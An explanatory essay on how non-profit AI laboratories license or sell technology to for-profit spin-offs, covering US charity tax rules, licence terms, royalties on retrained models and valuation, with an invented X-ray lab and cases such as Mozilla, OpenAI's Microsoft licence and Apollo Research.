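# Non-profit organisations that spin off for-profit AI companies in return for licence payments and funding

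## What the arrangement is and why non-profits use it

A non-profit organisation that has developed artificial intelligence sometimes sets up a for-profit company to sell it. The non-profit gives the company rights to the technology, and in return the company pays it a share of sales, issues it shares, promises it future funding, or combines these. Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox web browser, formed a similar company in 2005, long before the present AI industry. OpenAI, which began as a non-profit research laboratory in 2015, formed one in 2019. Smaller AI laboratories have since made similar arrangements, with some important differences. Few of the contracts are public, and much of what outsiders know about them comes from the organisations' own announcements.

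### An invented case

Suppose Harbour Lab, a non-profit, spends $10 million of donations on a model that reads chest X-rays. Hospitals ask to use it. The lab forms a company, Harbour Health, and signs a contract granting it a licence, which is permission to use intellectual property that the lab continues to own. If the lab transferred ownership instead, the contract would be an assignment. Harbour Health agrees to pay a royalty of 5% of its sales. It also makes a funding commitment of $1 million a year towards the lab's research.

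The company may now copy the code and the model's weights (the numbers that a model acquires in training) and sell access to hospitals, within the limits of the licence. In return, if the company has sales of $20 million in a year, the lab receives $1 million in royalties and another $1 million under the commitment. If sales are only $2 million, the royalty falls to $100,000 and the lab depends almost entirely on the commitment, which is worth something only if it is legally binding and the company can afford to pay.

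Say that twelve of the lab's thirty engineers also move to the company, where they receive shares as part of their pay, and that the lab's director runs both organisations for a while. Harbour Health needs $30 million to get through regulatory approval and hire a sales team, so it sells 60% of its shares to investors. Those investors would normally choose the board, but Harbour Lab wrote into the company's charter that the lab appoints a majority of the directors, so it keeps control with a minority of the shares.

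This already creates a conflict, because the company cannot spend the money it pays in royalties on engineers or return it to its investors. The lab's own people also represented both sides when the agreement was signed, so nobody really bargained over the 5%. An unrelated company might have agreed to 10%, or refused to pay more than 2%.

### What a non-profit may do with its assets and surplus

Harbour Lab would be a 501(c)(3), named after the section of the US federal tax code that exempts charities, including scientific and educational ones, from income tax. Under the main rules, which the US tax authority, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), sets out in *Exemption requirements*, such an organisation must operate exclusively for its exempt purposes, and none of its earnings may go to a private shareholder or individual. A non-profit may still charge for services, sell property and make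 a surplus, but it has no owners to pay the surplus to and must use the money for its exempt purposes.

A longer guide, the IRS's *Disqualifying and Non-Exempt Activities, Inurement and Private Benefit* (2025), separates two ways of breaking the rule. Inurement, which is banned completely, happens when an insider (someone with real influence over the organisation, such as a founder, director or key employee) takes some of its earnings or assets. Private benefit is wider and covers gains to anyone, including outsiders, from what the charity does. The IRS tolerates these gains if they are incidental, meaning that they are a necessary by-product of the public good and small compared with it. In one of its examples, an organisation preserved a lake for public recreation and could not do so without also benefiting the people who owned property there.

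Charities may still pay their insiders reasonable salaries, and buy from or sell to them at fair market value, which is the price that a willing and informed buyer and seller would agree on if neither were under pressure to deal. The IRS looks at whether the people in control protected the charity's interests at every stage and dealt at arm's length, meaning on terms that unrelated parties would have reached. A deal that fails this test is unacceptable even if the charity later makes money on it.

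For Harbour Lab, a licence at a fair royalty is allowable in principle even if the director owns shares in the company. A licence at half the fair royalty gives the other half to the company's shareholders. If the director is one of them, this is inurement, and the lab could lose its exemption. The IRS lists a sale of property for less than its fair market value among its examples of inurement. Since the 1990s the IRS has also had a lesser penalty, a tax on the insider of 25% of the excess, with a further 200% if nobody corrects the transaction in time. An insider who gained $1 million too much would owe $250,000, plus $2 million if the transaction was not corrected in time. If none of the shareholders has ties to the lab, the cheap licence is still a private benefit, and the lab could also lose its exemption for that. The IRS guide cites a 1979 case, *est of Hawaii*, in which the courts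 found that the supposed charity existed to subsidise for-profit corporations.

The ban on paying earnings to shareholders also prevents a non-profit from raising money by selling shares in itself. A share is a claim on profits, so selling one would promise the non-profit's net earnings to a private shareholder, which section 501(c)(3) forbids. Someone with $30 million to invest in Harbour Lab can do little with it except donate it or lend it. The lab can, however, own shares in a separate company.

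A non-profit can therefore use a controlled subsidiary, a separate company whose board the parent has the power to appoint. The parent may hold all of the shares or only a few. Non-profits have long had such subsidiaries. In an interview with Rob Wiblin, *Rose Chan Loui on OpenAI's gambit to ditch its nonprofit* (2024), the UCLA non-profit law specialist gave the example of a charity that owns a spaghetti factory. The factory would pay tax, since pasta has nothing to do with the charitable purpose, and the remaining profit would go to the parent. Most of the subsidiaries that Chan Loui had seen were wholly owned or nearly so, and Harbour Health, which is 60% owned by outside investors, is already unusual in this respect.

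Many of the newer AI companies are public benefit corporations (PBCs). Under the Delaware Code's *Public benefit corporation defined; contents of certificate of incorporation* (2021), a PBC is a for-profit corporation whose managers must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a public benefit named in its founding certificate. A PBC can sell shares like any other company. Its legal form does not determine who picks the directors, and it need not have any connection with a non-profit. The balancing duty is not very strong. ITPro's *OpenAI is shifting to a for-profit corporate structure* quotes Ann Lipton, a professor of corporate law at Tulane, who told Reuters that a PBC has no "real enforcement power behind it" and that shareholders decide how to run the company.

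### The reasons for forming a company

OpenAI created a for-profit arm to raise capital. By 2019 it had raised about $130 million towards a goal of $1 billion, according to Chan Loui, and its leaders concluded that donations would not be enough. ITPro reports that they estimated at the time that they would need $10 billion to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI able to do any job that a person can. The for-profit arm raised $100 million in its first round and then $1 billion from Microsoft. Wiblin, who was sharply critical of what came later, argued that OpenAI would have become irrelevant if it had relied on donations, and Chan Loui agreed. This seems right for a laboratory that wants to train the largest models.

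The cost of computing explains the arrangement less clearly for laboratories with smaller computing bills, which tend to cite demand from customers instead. FutureHouse, a non-profit in San Francisco that builds AI systems to do scientific research, launched a company called Edison Scientific in November 2025. In *Announcing Edison Scientific*, Rodriques and White (2025), who founded both, wrote that they had received many requests for higher usage limits after opening their platform that May, and that senior executives at six of the ten largest drug companies had approached them. Meeting this demand meant building a product, setting up payments and supporting users. They did not think philanthropic money should pay for that work, and preferred to keep donations for basic research that nobody else would fund. Investors have since supplied $70 million, according to Edison Scientific (2026).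 Apollo Research (2026), which tests the most advanced AI models for dangerous behaviour, similarly said when it announced its own change into a PBC that demand for its work was growing fast and that it expected to find that demand hard to serve at scale as a non-profit.

A for-profit company can also help attract staff. A non-profit may pay a reasonable salary, even a large one, but it cannot offer a stake in its own growth. OpenAI could do so from 2019, when employees became part-owners of the new partnership, and OpenAI's *Our structure* still lists attracting and retaining talent as one purpose of the company's present form. But shares can also affect employees' loyalties. When the non-profit's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, the staff wanted him back, and Chan Loui points out that they all had an interest in the for-profit. The non-profit's former staff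 had moved to the company, which left few people to defend the non-profit.

Harbour Lab could instead form no company and charge hospitals for readings, since many charities, including hospitals, live on fees. The lab would keep all of its technology and would not have to price a licence. But it could fund its growth only from gifts, loans and its own surplus, and it would have to show that selling X-ray readings served its charitable purpose, because a 501(c)(3) may devote no more than an insubstantial part of its activity to anything else. Insiders could also still profit improperly. In a 1966 case that the IRS describes, which involved no subsidiary, the founding doctors of Sonora Community Hospital had private arrangements that brought them a third of the gross receipts of its X-ray department and laboratory. The hospital gave almost no free care, and the court held that it was not operating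 for charitable purposes.

Fees would also partly answer the point about donations. If drug companies are already waiting to pay, their payments can cover the cost of serving them. The non-profit would still need money to get started, but its shortfall would be smaller than OpenAI's.

These reasons justify different degrees of separation, though announcements tend not to distinguish between them. A company that the non-profit owns outright is enough to serve customers and keep donations apart from commerce. Mozilla's founders chose this structure, in which the Mozilla Foundation owned all of the new corporation and ruled out stock options and outside shareholders. A non-profit has to let other owners in only if it needs investors' money or shares to give to staff. Even then, it doesn't have to give up control of the board, and the pressure to do so comes from what investors will accept. When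 OpenAI set out a plan to restructure in late 2024, it wrote that investors "need conventional equity and less structural bespokeness", as quoted by ITPro. Yet in the restructuring that OpenAI completed in October 2025, investors got conventional shares and the non-profit kept the right to appoint the directors.

### Subsidiary, spin-out or conversion

Organisations' own names for these changes do little to distinguish them. Edison is a "commercial spinout" and Apollo was "spinning off", though the two did different things. Sorting the cases by what happened is more useful. In a controlled subsidiary, the non-profit can appoint the company's board. An independent spin-out takes over technology or staff from a non-profit that does not control it. In a conversion, a for-profit company takes over the non-profit's main activity and assets, which may leave a grant-making foundation or very little.

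These arrangements differ mainly in who owns the technology afterwards, who appoints the company's board, and which organisation does the main work. The answers can differ within a single arrangement. For example, a non-profit may keep every legal right of control over a company that now does all the work donors originally gave money to support.

Mozilla is the clearest case. The Mozilla Foundation kept the trademarks and other intellectual property and licensed them to its subsidiary, the Mozilla Corporation. Although Firefox development moved to the Corporation and the Foundation narrowed its own work to governance and policy, the Foundation controls the Corporation as its sole owner, with all the votes.

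OpenAI in 2019 was also one by the test of votes, since the non-profit governed the new partnership and the operating company beneath it. But the researchers and the technology moved to the company, so by the third test something close to a conversion had already taken place. The 2025 restructuring left this mixture in place. The non-profit, now the OpenAI Foundation, appoints all the directors of OpenAI Group PBC, according to OpenAI, and at closing it held 26% of the shares, slightly less than Microsoft. The main work is plainly done in the company. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) puts the Foundation's grants during 2025 at about $41 million, which is small beside its holdings. The plan Chan Loui discussed in 2024 would have completed the conversion, leaving the non-profit a minority shareholder with no power to dismiss the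 chief executive.

Edison Scientific looks like an independent spin-out. FutureHouse describes the two organisations as independent, with separate governance, although they share a chief executive. FutureHouse continues to do basic research, so its main work has not simply moved to the company. The AI systems that began under the FutureHouse name are now part of Edison's platform, and FutureHouse "has access to Edison's technology", which is the reverse of the flow in the invented case. That wording suggests that ownership passed to the company, but neither FutureHouse's account nor the founders' announcement specifies whether the technology was licensed or assigned, what Edison paid, or whether FutureHouse holds any shares.

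Apollo Research started differently, as a project under a fiscal sponsor, an established charity that lets a project without its own tax exemption operate under the charity's. Apollo told donors to send their gifts to its sponsor, Rethink Priorities, which would pass them on in full. Such a sponsor can give only limited support to a project that becomes a business. In a reply under *Announcing SparkWell*, a post about another sponsorship programme, the organisers wrote that as a 501(c)(3) they could not directly support for-profit entities, though they could support work with a clear public benefit.

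When Apollo left, the new PBC bought the intellectual property at a price set by an outside firm's valuation. Apollo Research mentions no right for the old non-profit to appoint directors, but it reserves board seats for "mission directors" who are independent of both the company and its funders. The PBC does the research, policy work and product development. As of January 2026, the non-profit aimed to spend its remaining funds on its mission, but its future was otherwise undecided. By all three tests, this arrangement is closer to a conversion than to a subsidiary.

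Neither Edison nor Apollo fits the strict definition, in which a non-profit parent controls the company and earns a continuing income from licensing to it, but both raise the same awkward questions as arrangements that do. Donors paid for FutureHouse's systems, with Eric and Wendy Schmidt making its first two years possible, and a company with private investors now sells them. Whether FutureHouse got fair value, and who represented it when the terms were set, matters as much as it would at Harbour Lab. Rodriques and White promised strict controls against self-dealing and private benefit but did not publish them.

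It is unclear who the seller was in Apollo's case, because the announcement refers only to "the non-profit entity". Northeastern University School of Law's *Fiscal Sponsorships* (2025) describes two common forms of sponsorship. In the comprehensive form, the sponsor employs the project's staff and owns its assets. In the lighter form, the project is a separate organisation that receives grants. If Apollo had the comprehensive form, the seller was legally Rethink Priorities, a charity with its own leadership and some reason to insist on a fair price. If it had the lighter form, Apollo's own people may have been on both sides of the sale, and the fairness of the price would depend much more on the outside valuation.

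## What the non-profit hands over

Harbour Lab, the invented non-profit with the X-ray model, can transfer the code that trains and runs the model, the weights, and the training data, which consists of scans labelled by radiologists. It can also transfer its name, which hospitals know, and any patents it holds on a method. Its engineers also have unpublished know-how, such as which training runs failed or which makes of scanner cause the model to make errors.

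The law treats code, model weights and data differently. Copyright covers code as soon as someone writes it. Whether it covers weights is unsettled, because a training process produces them rather than a person, so laboratories protect them mostly through secrecy and contracts. Data comes with obligations to the people it describes. These became a problem for Crisis Text Line, a charity that counsels people by text message, when it licensed conversation data to its spin-off Loris.ai.

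The lab also has to own what it transfers. Anderson (2023), a solicitor, explains in *Legal perspectives on: The complexities and considerations when spinning out companies*, a paper about British universities, that some funders own the results, some must consent to commercial use, and some can take the rights back if nobody commercialises them. Anderson also recommends a written assignment from every inventor, because academics' contracts typically don't state that inventing is part of the job. Without one, a visiting student who wrote part of Harbour Lab's code might still own that part.

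### When the team has left or the work is already public

Once the team has moved, a licence over the code gives the lab little leverage over the company. Copyright protects the code as written but not the ideas in it, so the twelve engineers who left for Harbour Health can write a new version that does the same job. The lab may no longer have anyone who can maintain the old one. If the lab withdrew the licence, the company would need perhaps a year to rebuild, and the lab would get back a model it could not improve.

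After Altman's dismissal in 2023, Microsoft prepared a new subsidiary over a weekend and offered to hire him and his colleagues. GeekWire reports from court filings that Microsoft put the cost of absorbing the staff at roughly $25 billion, nearly twice what it had agreed to invest in OpenAI by then. The sum was meant to match the pay and unvested shares that employees stood to lose, so it does not measure the value of their know-how. Still, Microsoft was prepared to pay that much more for the staff even though it already had a licence to OpenAI's technology.

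A non-profit can limit the damage by keeping some of its engineers, or by requiring the company to deliver documented code and current model weights every few months. It usually cannot stop staff from leaving. California, where many of these laboratories are, voids most agreements not to work for a competitor.

A non-profit has less to license if it has already released its work openly. If Harbour Lab has published its code and weights under a permissive open-source licence, Harbour Health can use them for free, like anyone else. The lab can still license its name, its unpublished data and any future versions. Under its guidelines for spin-off companies, Carnegie Mellon University (2026) normally takes 3% of the shares when a company licenses unpatented technology such as software. It offers a simpler agreement at 1% for researchers who want to release their work as open source.

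### Licence or assignment

Under an assignment, Harbour Health would own the model and could change it, sell it or pledge it to a bank. The lab would have only the price and whatever promises it had written into the contract. Under a licence, the lab could set conditions, end the licence if the company broke them, and license the model to other companies unless it had promised not to.

Investors tend to prefer that the company own the intellectual property rather than license it. Anderson writes that many investors ask universities to assign it to the company, that universities have become better at resisting, and that some universities agree only once the company has raised a set amount of money. Carnegie Mellon always grants a licence instead. But a licence that is exclusive, permanent, irrevocable and valid for every use leaves the non-profit with little more than the title of owner.

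OpenAI's founders first intended the non-profit to own the technology. The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026) describes a June 2015 email in which Sam Altman proposed to Elon Musk that "the technology would be owned by the foundation", with five people deciding on its use in doubtful cases. By 2019 the technology had moved to the for-profit company.

Luthien, a small AI safety organisation, announced that it was changing from a non-profit into a PBC, partly because it had joined a start-up programme that accepts only for-profit companies. According to Luthien, the non-profit had nothing to hand over, and there was no price to set, because the founders had signed technology assignment agreements at incorporation that gave all their intellectual property directly to the PBC. This arrangement is simple, and investors like it, but founders can assign only what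 they own, and code that people write as employees normally belongs to their employer. Any code the founders wrote as employees of the non-profit would therefore have needed a transfer. Luthien does not mention any such code. It says that it dealt with the non-profit's funders case by case.

### Who may use the technology, and for what

Under an exclusive licence, only the company may use the technology, and investors often insist on one because it keeps competitors out. But if the company stalls, the technology sits unused and the lab can't offer it to anyone else. Carnegie Mellon calls this a "dead" licence and guards against it with milestones, including a first round of financing, first commercial sales and minimum revenue during the first five years. If the company misses them, the university may make the licence non-exclusive or end it.

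An exclusive licence can also be limited to a "field of use". Harbour Health might get the sole right to use the model to read chest X-rays for hospitals, while the lab stays free to license it for veterinary clinics or tuberculosis screening. Without this limit, the company also gets exclusive rights to every use found later, at a price both sides set with only one use in mind.

The company will need some right to sublicense the technology, meaning to let others use it, to work with, say, a maker of hospital software. The lab should require the other firm to accept the same conditions, and should take a share of what that firm pays. Otherwise Harbour Health could sublicense the model for a token fee to a sister company, which would make all the sales and owe the lab no royalty.

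Ownership of improvements matters more in AI than in most fields because models become outdated so quickly. If Harbour Health owns every later version and owes the lab no access to them, the lab will own an obsolete model within a few years. The usual remedy is a "grant-back", a licence that lets the non-profit use the company's improvements. Investors reasonably object that they are paying for work that others will use free, but limiting the grant-back to non-commercial research addresses most of this concern. FutureHouse's access to Edison's technology may depend on an undisclosed clause of this kind.

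The lab also needs to reserve rights over the original model. An exclusive licence can exclude even the owner, in which case Harbour Lab would infringe it by using its own model for research. A right to publish the model is harder to negotiate, because a public release gives competitors what the company is paying for. One compromise would let the lab release each version two years after the company replaces it.

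Safety conditions can forbid certain uses, require tests before a release or let the non-profit suspend sales. In another 2015 email that The Verge describes, Altman planned bylaws requiring the board's consent to release technology that might endanger humanity, and the researchers' contracts would refer to this rule. Bylaws bind the organisation that adopts them, so if a separate company holds the technology, the non-profit needs the same condition in the licence or enough control of the company to impose it. The wording has to be specific, because a duty to act "responsibly" gives a court little to enforce. The non-profit also needs a milder remedy than ending the whole licence, because ending it would cut off the licence income, and the non-profit would hesitate to do that over anything short of a disaster.

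### Checking, ending and selling the licence

An audit clause lets the lab inspect the company's books, so it doesn't have to accept whatever sales figures the company reports. In an AI licence, the clause should also cover training records, since these may be the only evidence of whether a new model was derived from the old one.

Termination clauses list the events that end the licence, such as unpaid royalties, missed milestones or a breach of the safety conditions. They should also specify what the lab gets back. If the contract returns only the rights the lab originally granted, the lab recovers an outdated model, while the current code, weights and customer records stay with the company. It also helps to specify whether the company must delete its copies and how long hospitals may keep using a product they depend on.

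These promises are weakest when the company becomes insolvent. A non-profit that has assigned its technology may have a clause returning it if the company fails, but Anderson explains that such clauses are generally unenforceable under English insolvency law, and that a university usually has to buy its invention back from the liquidator at the market price. A licence should be safer, but the non-profit may still be unable to end it. A British law of 2020 stops suppliers of goods and services from ending contracts because a customer is insolvent. Anderson thinks a licence is neither a good nor a service, but the government said it meant to include software and patent licences. US bankruptcy law also overrides many clauses that end a contract on insolvency, with exceptions for some licences. The non-profit would do better to tie termination to earlier signs of trouble, such as a missed payment,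 and to act on them before insolvency proceedings begin.

If the licence only forbids Harbour Health to transfer it to anyone else, a large technology firm can buy all of Harbour Health's shares without breaking that rule, because the same company still holds the licence. The lab therefore needs a change-of-control clause, which might require its consent to a sale or let it end the licence if the buyer refuses the safety conditions. Under Carnegie Mellon's guidelines, the effects of a sale are mainly financial. Royalties start earlier, and the university loses its right to buy into later share issues.

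### Royalties on a retrained model

Suppose Harbour Health pays a 5% royalty and releases four versions of its product, each sold for one year. The first is the lab's model unchanged. For the second, the company trains the lab's weights further on new scans, which changes nearly every weight slightly. The third is a new, larger network that learns by imitating the second version's answers, a method called distillation. For the fourth, the company rewrites the code and trains from scratch on scans it has bought, so only the engineers' know-how still comes from the lab.

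What the company owes depends on how the contract defines the product that earns a royalty.

| Version | Sales | Royalty on "the licensed model" only | Royalty on that model and its descendants | Royalty on all X-ray products |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Unchanged | $20 million | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| 2. Trained further | $40 million | None | $2 million | $2 million |
| 3. Distilled | $60 million | None | $3 million | $3 million |
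| 4. Built afresh | $100 million | None | None | $5 million |
| Total | $220 million | $1 million | $6 million | $11 million |

The narrow definition is nearly worthless to the lab, since any serious company will retrain the model within a year or so. The middle definition has to specify that a descendant is any model that starts from the licensed weights, or learns from the licensed model's outputs or the lab's data, whether directly or through intermediate models. Copyright law is a poor substitute for that wording, because the third version of a model may contain none of the first version's weights or code. Carnegie Mellon charges royalties on products "based upon technology licensed", which plausibly covers the second version, but it is debatable whether it covers the third.

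The widest definition covers every later version, so the company would pay royalties even on a fourth version that it built itself. The lab could reply that it gave the company its start and its engineers. A royalty rate that falls with each generation would account for both points. Shares avoid the problem because their value doesn't depend on how much of the original model remains in later versions. Carnegie Mellon takes shares and no royalty when the technology is unpatented.

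### Mozilla's trademarks

A name keeps its value longer than code does. Firefox is open-source software, so anyone may copy the browser, change it and give it away without paying Mozilla, but they need the Mozilla Foundation's permission to call the result Firefox. The Mozilla Corporation pays the Foundation royalties for the name. Even if the Corporation's engineers rewrite the whole browser, the company still needs the licence to release it under the name people know.

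Mozilla has enforced the distinction between code and name. In 2006 it objected to how Debian, a free operating system built by volunteers, used the Firefox name on a modified version of the browser. Debian kept the code and shipped the browser as "Iceweasel" for about ten years.

A trademark licence also gives the owner a reason to supervise. Under US law, an owner who lets others use a mark without controlling the quality of what they sell can lose the mark, so these licences normally include standards and a right to inspect. This adds little control for Mozilla, because the Foundation already owns the whole company. It would matter more to Harbour Lab, which owns a minority of its company. But hospitals choose an X-ray reader mainly for its accuracy, and Harbour Health would lose much less by changing its name than Firefox would.

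### The licence OpenAI granted to Microsoft

The best-documented AI licence with a safety purpose was granted by OpenAI's company to an investor, Microsoft. In July 2019 OpenAI announced that it would license "some of our pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. GeekWire reports that Microsoft received a commercial licence and exclusive rights to supply cloud computing in return for its investment. The 36-page contract became public in 2026 as an exhibit in Musk's lawsuit. According to *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), it defines AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work".

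CryptoSlate's *AGI is excluded from IP licenses with Microsoft should it be attained* quotes a later statement in which OpenAI explained the exclusion. The non-profit's board would determine when OpenAI had reached AGI, and such a system would fall outside the licence and Microsoft's other commercial terms. So Microsoft could sell the early products, while the non-profit could withhold the technology it existed to guard.

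The weak point was deciding whether AGI had arrived. There is no agreed test for whether a system outperforms humans at most valuable work, and Rose Chan Loui pointed out in her interview with Wiblin that the for-profit side had a strong incentive to say that AGI had not arrived. Microsoft, by contrast, feared that OpenAI would declare AGI early to escape the contract, Fortune (2025) reports. A 2023 agreement between the two companies reportedly added a financial test. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) cites a report by The Information that AGI would count as achieved only when OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. This test measures earning power, so a system could be dangerous long before meeting it.

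In October 2025, alongside its restructuring, OpenAI agreed new terms with Microsoft. OpenAI (2025) summarised them but did not publish the contract. Microsoft's rights to models and products now ran through 2032 and included models made after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails". This ended the original exclusion. Microsoft's rights would stay exclusive, and OpenAI would keep sharing revenue with it, until an independent panel of experts verified a declaration of AGI.

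Microsoft also kept rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first. These rights covered models meant only for research or internal use. Microsoft also kept its rights to model architecture, weights and the code for running and fine-tuning models, which were not subject to this earlier deadline. The new terms excluded OpenAI's consumer hardware.

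Microsoft gained the freedom to pursue AGI by itself or with others, which The Decoder reports it had been barred from doing until 2030. If it used OpenAI's technology to do so before anyone declared AGI, it would face limits on computing power, though these were well above the size of the systems used to train the leading models of the time. OpenAI gained the right to develop some products with third parties and to release open-weight models that met certain capability criteria. The right to release open-weight models suggests that the earlier contract had restricted public releases, which is odd for an organisation whose founding documents promised to distribute its technology for the public benefit.

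In a joint statement published by Microsoft in February 2026, the two companies described the exclusive licence and the definition of AGI as unchanged. Two months later they amended the contract again. Microsoft (2026) announced that its licence to models and products would still run through 2032 but would no longer be exclusive, and that OpenAI could offer its products through any cloud provider. Microsoft stopped paying OpenAI a share of revenue. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030 at the same percentage, up to a total cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison reads that phrase as the end of the AGI clause. This looks right for the payments and exclusivity, but the announcement does not mention the research methods or the expert panel, so their status is undisclosed.

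The amendment helped OpenAI commercially by letting it license the same technology to others, but it did not restore the non-profit's power to keep a model from Microsoft. According to 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI: The nonprofit refuses to die*, a safety committee of the non-profit's board can still halt a release, even of a system that would otherwise qualify. But halting a release does not cancel Microsoft's existing rights to the model. Neither company has published what the "safety guardrails" require, so it is unclear whether they allow OpenAI to refuse Microsoft access or only govern how Microsoft uses the model.

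A non-profit that owned the technology would have had more control, because a company cannot grant a wider licence than the one it holds. If OpenAI's non-profit had kept ownership and licensed its company only for technology short of AGI, Microsoft would have needed the non-profit's consent to obtain rights to later models. The board might have consented anyway, since it went ahead with the restructuring of October 2025. Harbour Lab can protect itself in the same way, by forbidding Harbour Health to grant an investor any rights that outlast the lab's licence or are exempt from its safety conditions.

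## How the price of the intellectual property is set

Harbour Lab must receive at least fair market value for its X-ray model, because a lower price would pass donors' money on to the company's shareholders. It may receive more than that, and it can take payment in cash, shares, royalties or a mixture.

The IRS has accepted a general promise of fair pricing as one safeguard among several. *Board Control of a Charity's Subsidiaries* (Aprill, Loui and Horwitz, 2024) describes a 2004 ruling about a university that formed a joint venture with a maker of interactive video training. The venture's governing documents required all its contracts and transactions to be at arm's length and at fair market value, and the IRS concluded that the university's tax exemption was safe. A promise like this still leaves the fair price to be worked out.

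### Cost, comparable deals and expected income

Valuers usually use one or more of three methods. The simplest is to estimate the cost of building the technology again. A buyer has little reason to pay more than that, plus whatever it would lose by waiting. Harbour Lab spent $10 million, but a second team could skip the failed experiments and might need only $4 million. Because cost has no fixed relation to demand, this method can overvalue an expensive model that no hospital wants and undervalue a cheap discovery that many buyers want. The estimate will also be too low if the lab's engineers have already moved to the company, because they could rebuild the model more cheaply than anyone else. A fair estimate would use the cost to a buyer who had not hired them.

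Another method is to look at what others paid for similar technology. This works well when there are many sales to compare, but few AI licences are public. Some of those are between a parent and its subsidiary, so they are poor evidence of what unrelated parties would agree to.

The income method starts from what the technology is likely to earn. Suppose Harbour Health expects sales of $10 million, $20 million and $30 million over three years, after which the model will be obsolete, and a fair royalty is 5%. The lab would receive $3 million in all. But the money comes later and might not come at all, so a valuer discounts it. At a discount rate of 25% a year, $1.25 expected in a year is worth $1 today, and each further year of waiting reduces the value by another fifth.

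| Year | Expected sales | Royalty at 5% | Divided by | Value today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10 million | $0.5 million | 1.25 | $0.40 million |
| 2 | $20 million | $1.0 million | 1.25² = 1.5625 | $0.64 million |
| 3 | $30 million | $1.5 million | 1.25³ ≈ 1.953 | $0.77 million |
| Total | $60 million | $3.0 million | | $1.81 million |

A buyer who accepted these assumptions should be willing to pay about $1.81 million now instead of the royalty. But that value depends heavily on the assumptions. At a royalty of 2% the licence is worth $0.72 million, and at 10% it is worth $3.62 million. Two more years of sales at $30 million would raise the value from $1.81 million to $2.91 million. The discount rate matters somewhat less, with a value of $2.18 million at 15% and $1.41 million at 40%.

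The income method is also limited by the shortage of comparable deals, because its royalty rate has to come from them. Its sales forecast usually comes from the company's managers, who know the business best but also gain from a low price.

### Why early AI research is so hard to price

If sales turn out ten times higher, at $100 million, $200 million and $300 million, a lab that kept the royalty receives $30 million instead of $3 million. A lab that sold its rights for $1.81 million gets nothing more. If hospitals buy nothing, the lab with the royalty gets nothing, while the seller still has its $1.81 million.

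A single forecast doesn't show how much of the licence's value comes from unlikely successes. The 25% discount rate covers both the wait and the risk of failure, and it helps to separate them. Suppose the rate for waiting alone is 10%, and there is a 70% chance of no sales, a 25% chance of the original forecast and a 5% chance of sales ten times the forecast. The licence is again worth about $1.81 million, but two-thirds of that comes from the 5% chance of a great success. If that chance is 10%, and the chance of failure 65%, the licence is worth $3.01 million. Nobody can reliably tell a 5% chance from a 10% chance for a technology that has no customers yet, so an honest valuer could defend either price.

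AI research is especially hard to price because its value depends heavily on what the buyer spends afterwards. A method that seems to have little practical use in a small model may become the basis of a product once someone trains a model with a thousand times more computing power. It is then hard to determine how much the method contributed to the product's value and how much came from the additional spending.

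The contract can partly correct this by making some of the price depend on later events. Milestone payments are fixed sums due when a specified event occurs, such as regulatory approval. If Harbour Lab had sold for $1.81 million plus $5 million once annual sales passed $100 million, it would have received $6.81 million in the tenfold case. This is still far below $30 million, because the payment stays the same however far the company exceeds the milestone. Shares have no such ceiling, and they gain value even if a larger firm buys the company before it has sold anything.

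The contract could also require an independent valuer to price the technology again after three years, or when investors next buy shares, and oblige the company to pay the lab part of any increase. The contract needs to fix the date and the formula, because a company that has done well will not want to reopen the price. It also needs to provide for a revaluation if someone buys the company before that date.

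### What universities charge

Universities often create companies from their research, and some publish their terms. Under the University of Manchester's *Guidance Note to 2025 IP Policy* (2025), a spin-out gives the university 10% of its shares if it licenses only the university's software, and 20% otherwise. In either case, it also pays a royalty of 1 to 5% of net sales (sales after deductions such as discounts and returns), depending on the maturity of the technology and the status of its intellectual property.

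The university gets more shares if it invests money. Experienced founders can ask to forgo its commercial help, but the university still keeps its shares, which suggests that the shares are the price of the technology and not a fee for services.

The 10% rate covers copyrighted code, including AI algorithms and models, together with the know-how essential to that code. It does not cover patented software, database rights or inventions made with AI. Harbour Lab is also handing over a collection of labelled scans, which might well carry database rights in Britain, so a similar deal at Manchester could cost 20%.

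These terms can be applied to Harbour Health, whose investors bought 60% of the shares for $30 million, making the remaining 40% worth $20 million. Under Manchester's terms, if the lab had held 10% of the company before the investment, its shares would now be worth $2 million, and a royalty would add between $0.36 million and $1.81 million on the original forecast. Carnegie Mellon's usual 3% of the shares, with no royalty, would be worth $600,000. Manchester would therefore charge roughly four to six times as much as Carnegie Mellon for much the same thing. Each university applies its percentages to good and bad inventions alike, so neither figure is a valuation of this particular technology.

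When a non-profit AI laboratory transfers its whole team to a company, the company receives a working laboratory, with its projects, reputation and customers, and the non-profit is left with money and some legal rights. By contrast, when a professor and two students leave a university to start a company, the university carries on much as before. The University of Manchester doesn't count know-how as intellectual property and accepts that it can "travel" with an employee, which is reasonable when only a few people leave.

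A fair price should reflect what an unrelated buyer would pay for the whole laboratory. A non-profit does not own its staff, who could resign and take their skills for nothing, but a company gains a great deal if they all arrive together, with the code and without a dispute, and an unrelated buyer would pay for that. University percentages are probably too low for this purpose, but they are a useful check, because a non-profit that transfers its entire operation for less than Manchester would charge for some code should have to justify the price.

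### Apollo Research's outside valuation

In January 2026 Apollo's new company bought the technology at an outside firm's valuation, but Apollo Research did not publish the price, the firm's name or the firm's valuation method.

An outside valuation protects the non-profit better than a figure the founders chose themselves. But the people who say they hired the valuer also describe themselves as the buyer, and they chose which intellectual property to transfer. Apollo does not mention a separate valuer for the seller. The product Apollo planned to sell, a tool for monitoring AI coding agents, was still at an early stage, so a valuation based on expected income would have depended heavily on the managers' own forecasts.

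Apollo also mentions no royalty, shares or later adjustment for the non-profit. If there were none, the non-profit is in the same position as the lab that took $1.81 million, and only the company's owners will gain if the company is a great success. The company raised money at about the same time, in a round led by the venture firm 50Y, and reported that investors had wanted to buy more than was on offer. Apollo did not disclose the price they paid either, though it would be a useful check on the valuation. The amount the non-profit receives matters to its remaining work, which may include support for research on AI systems that scheme against their developers.

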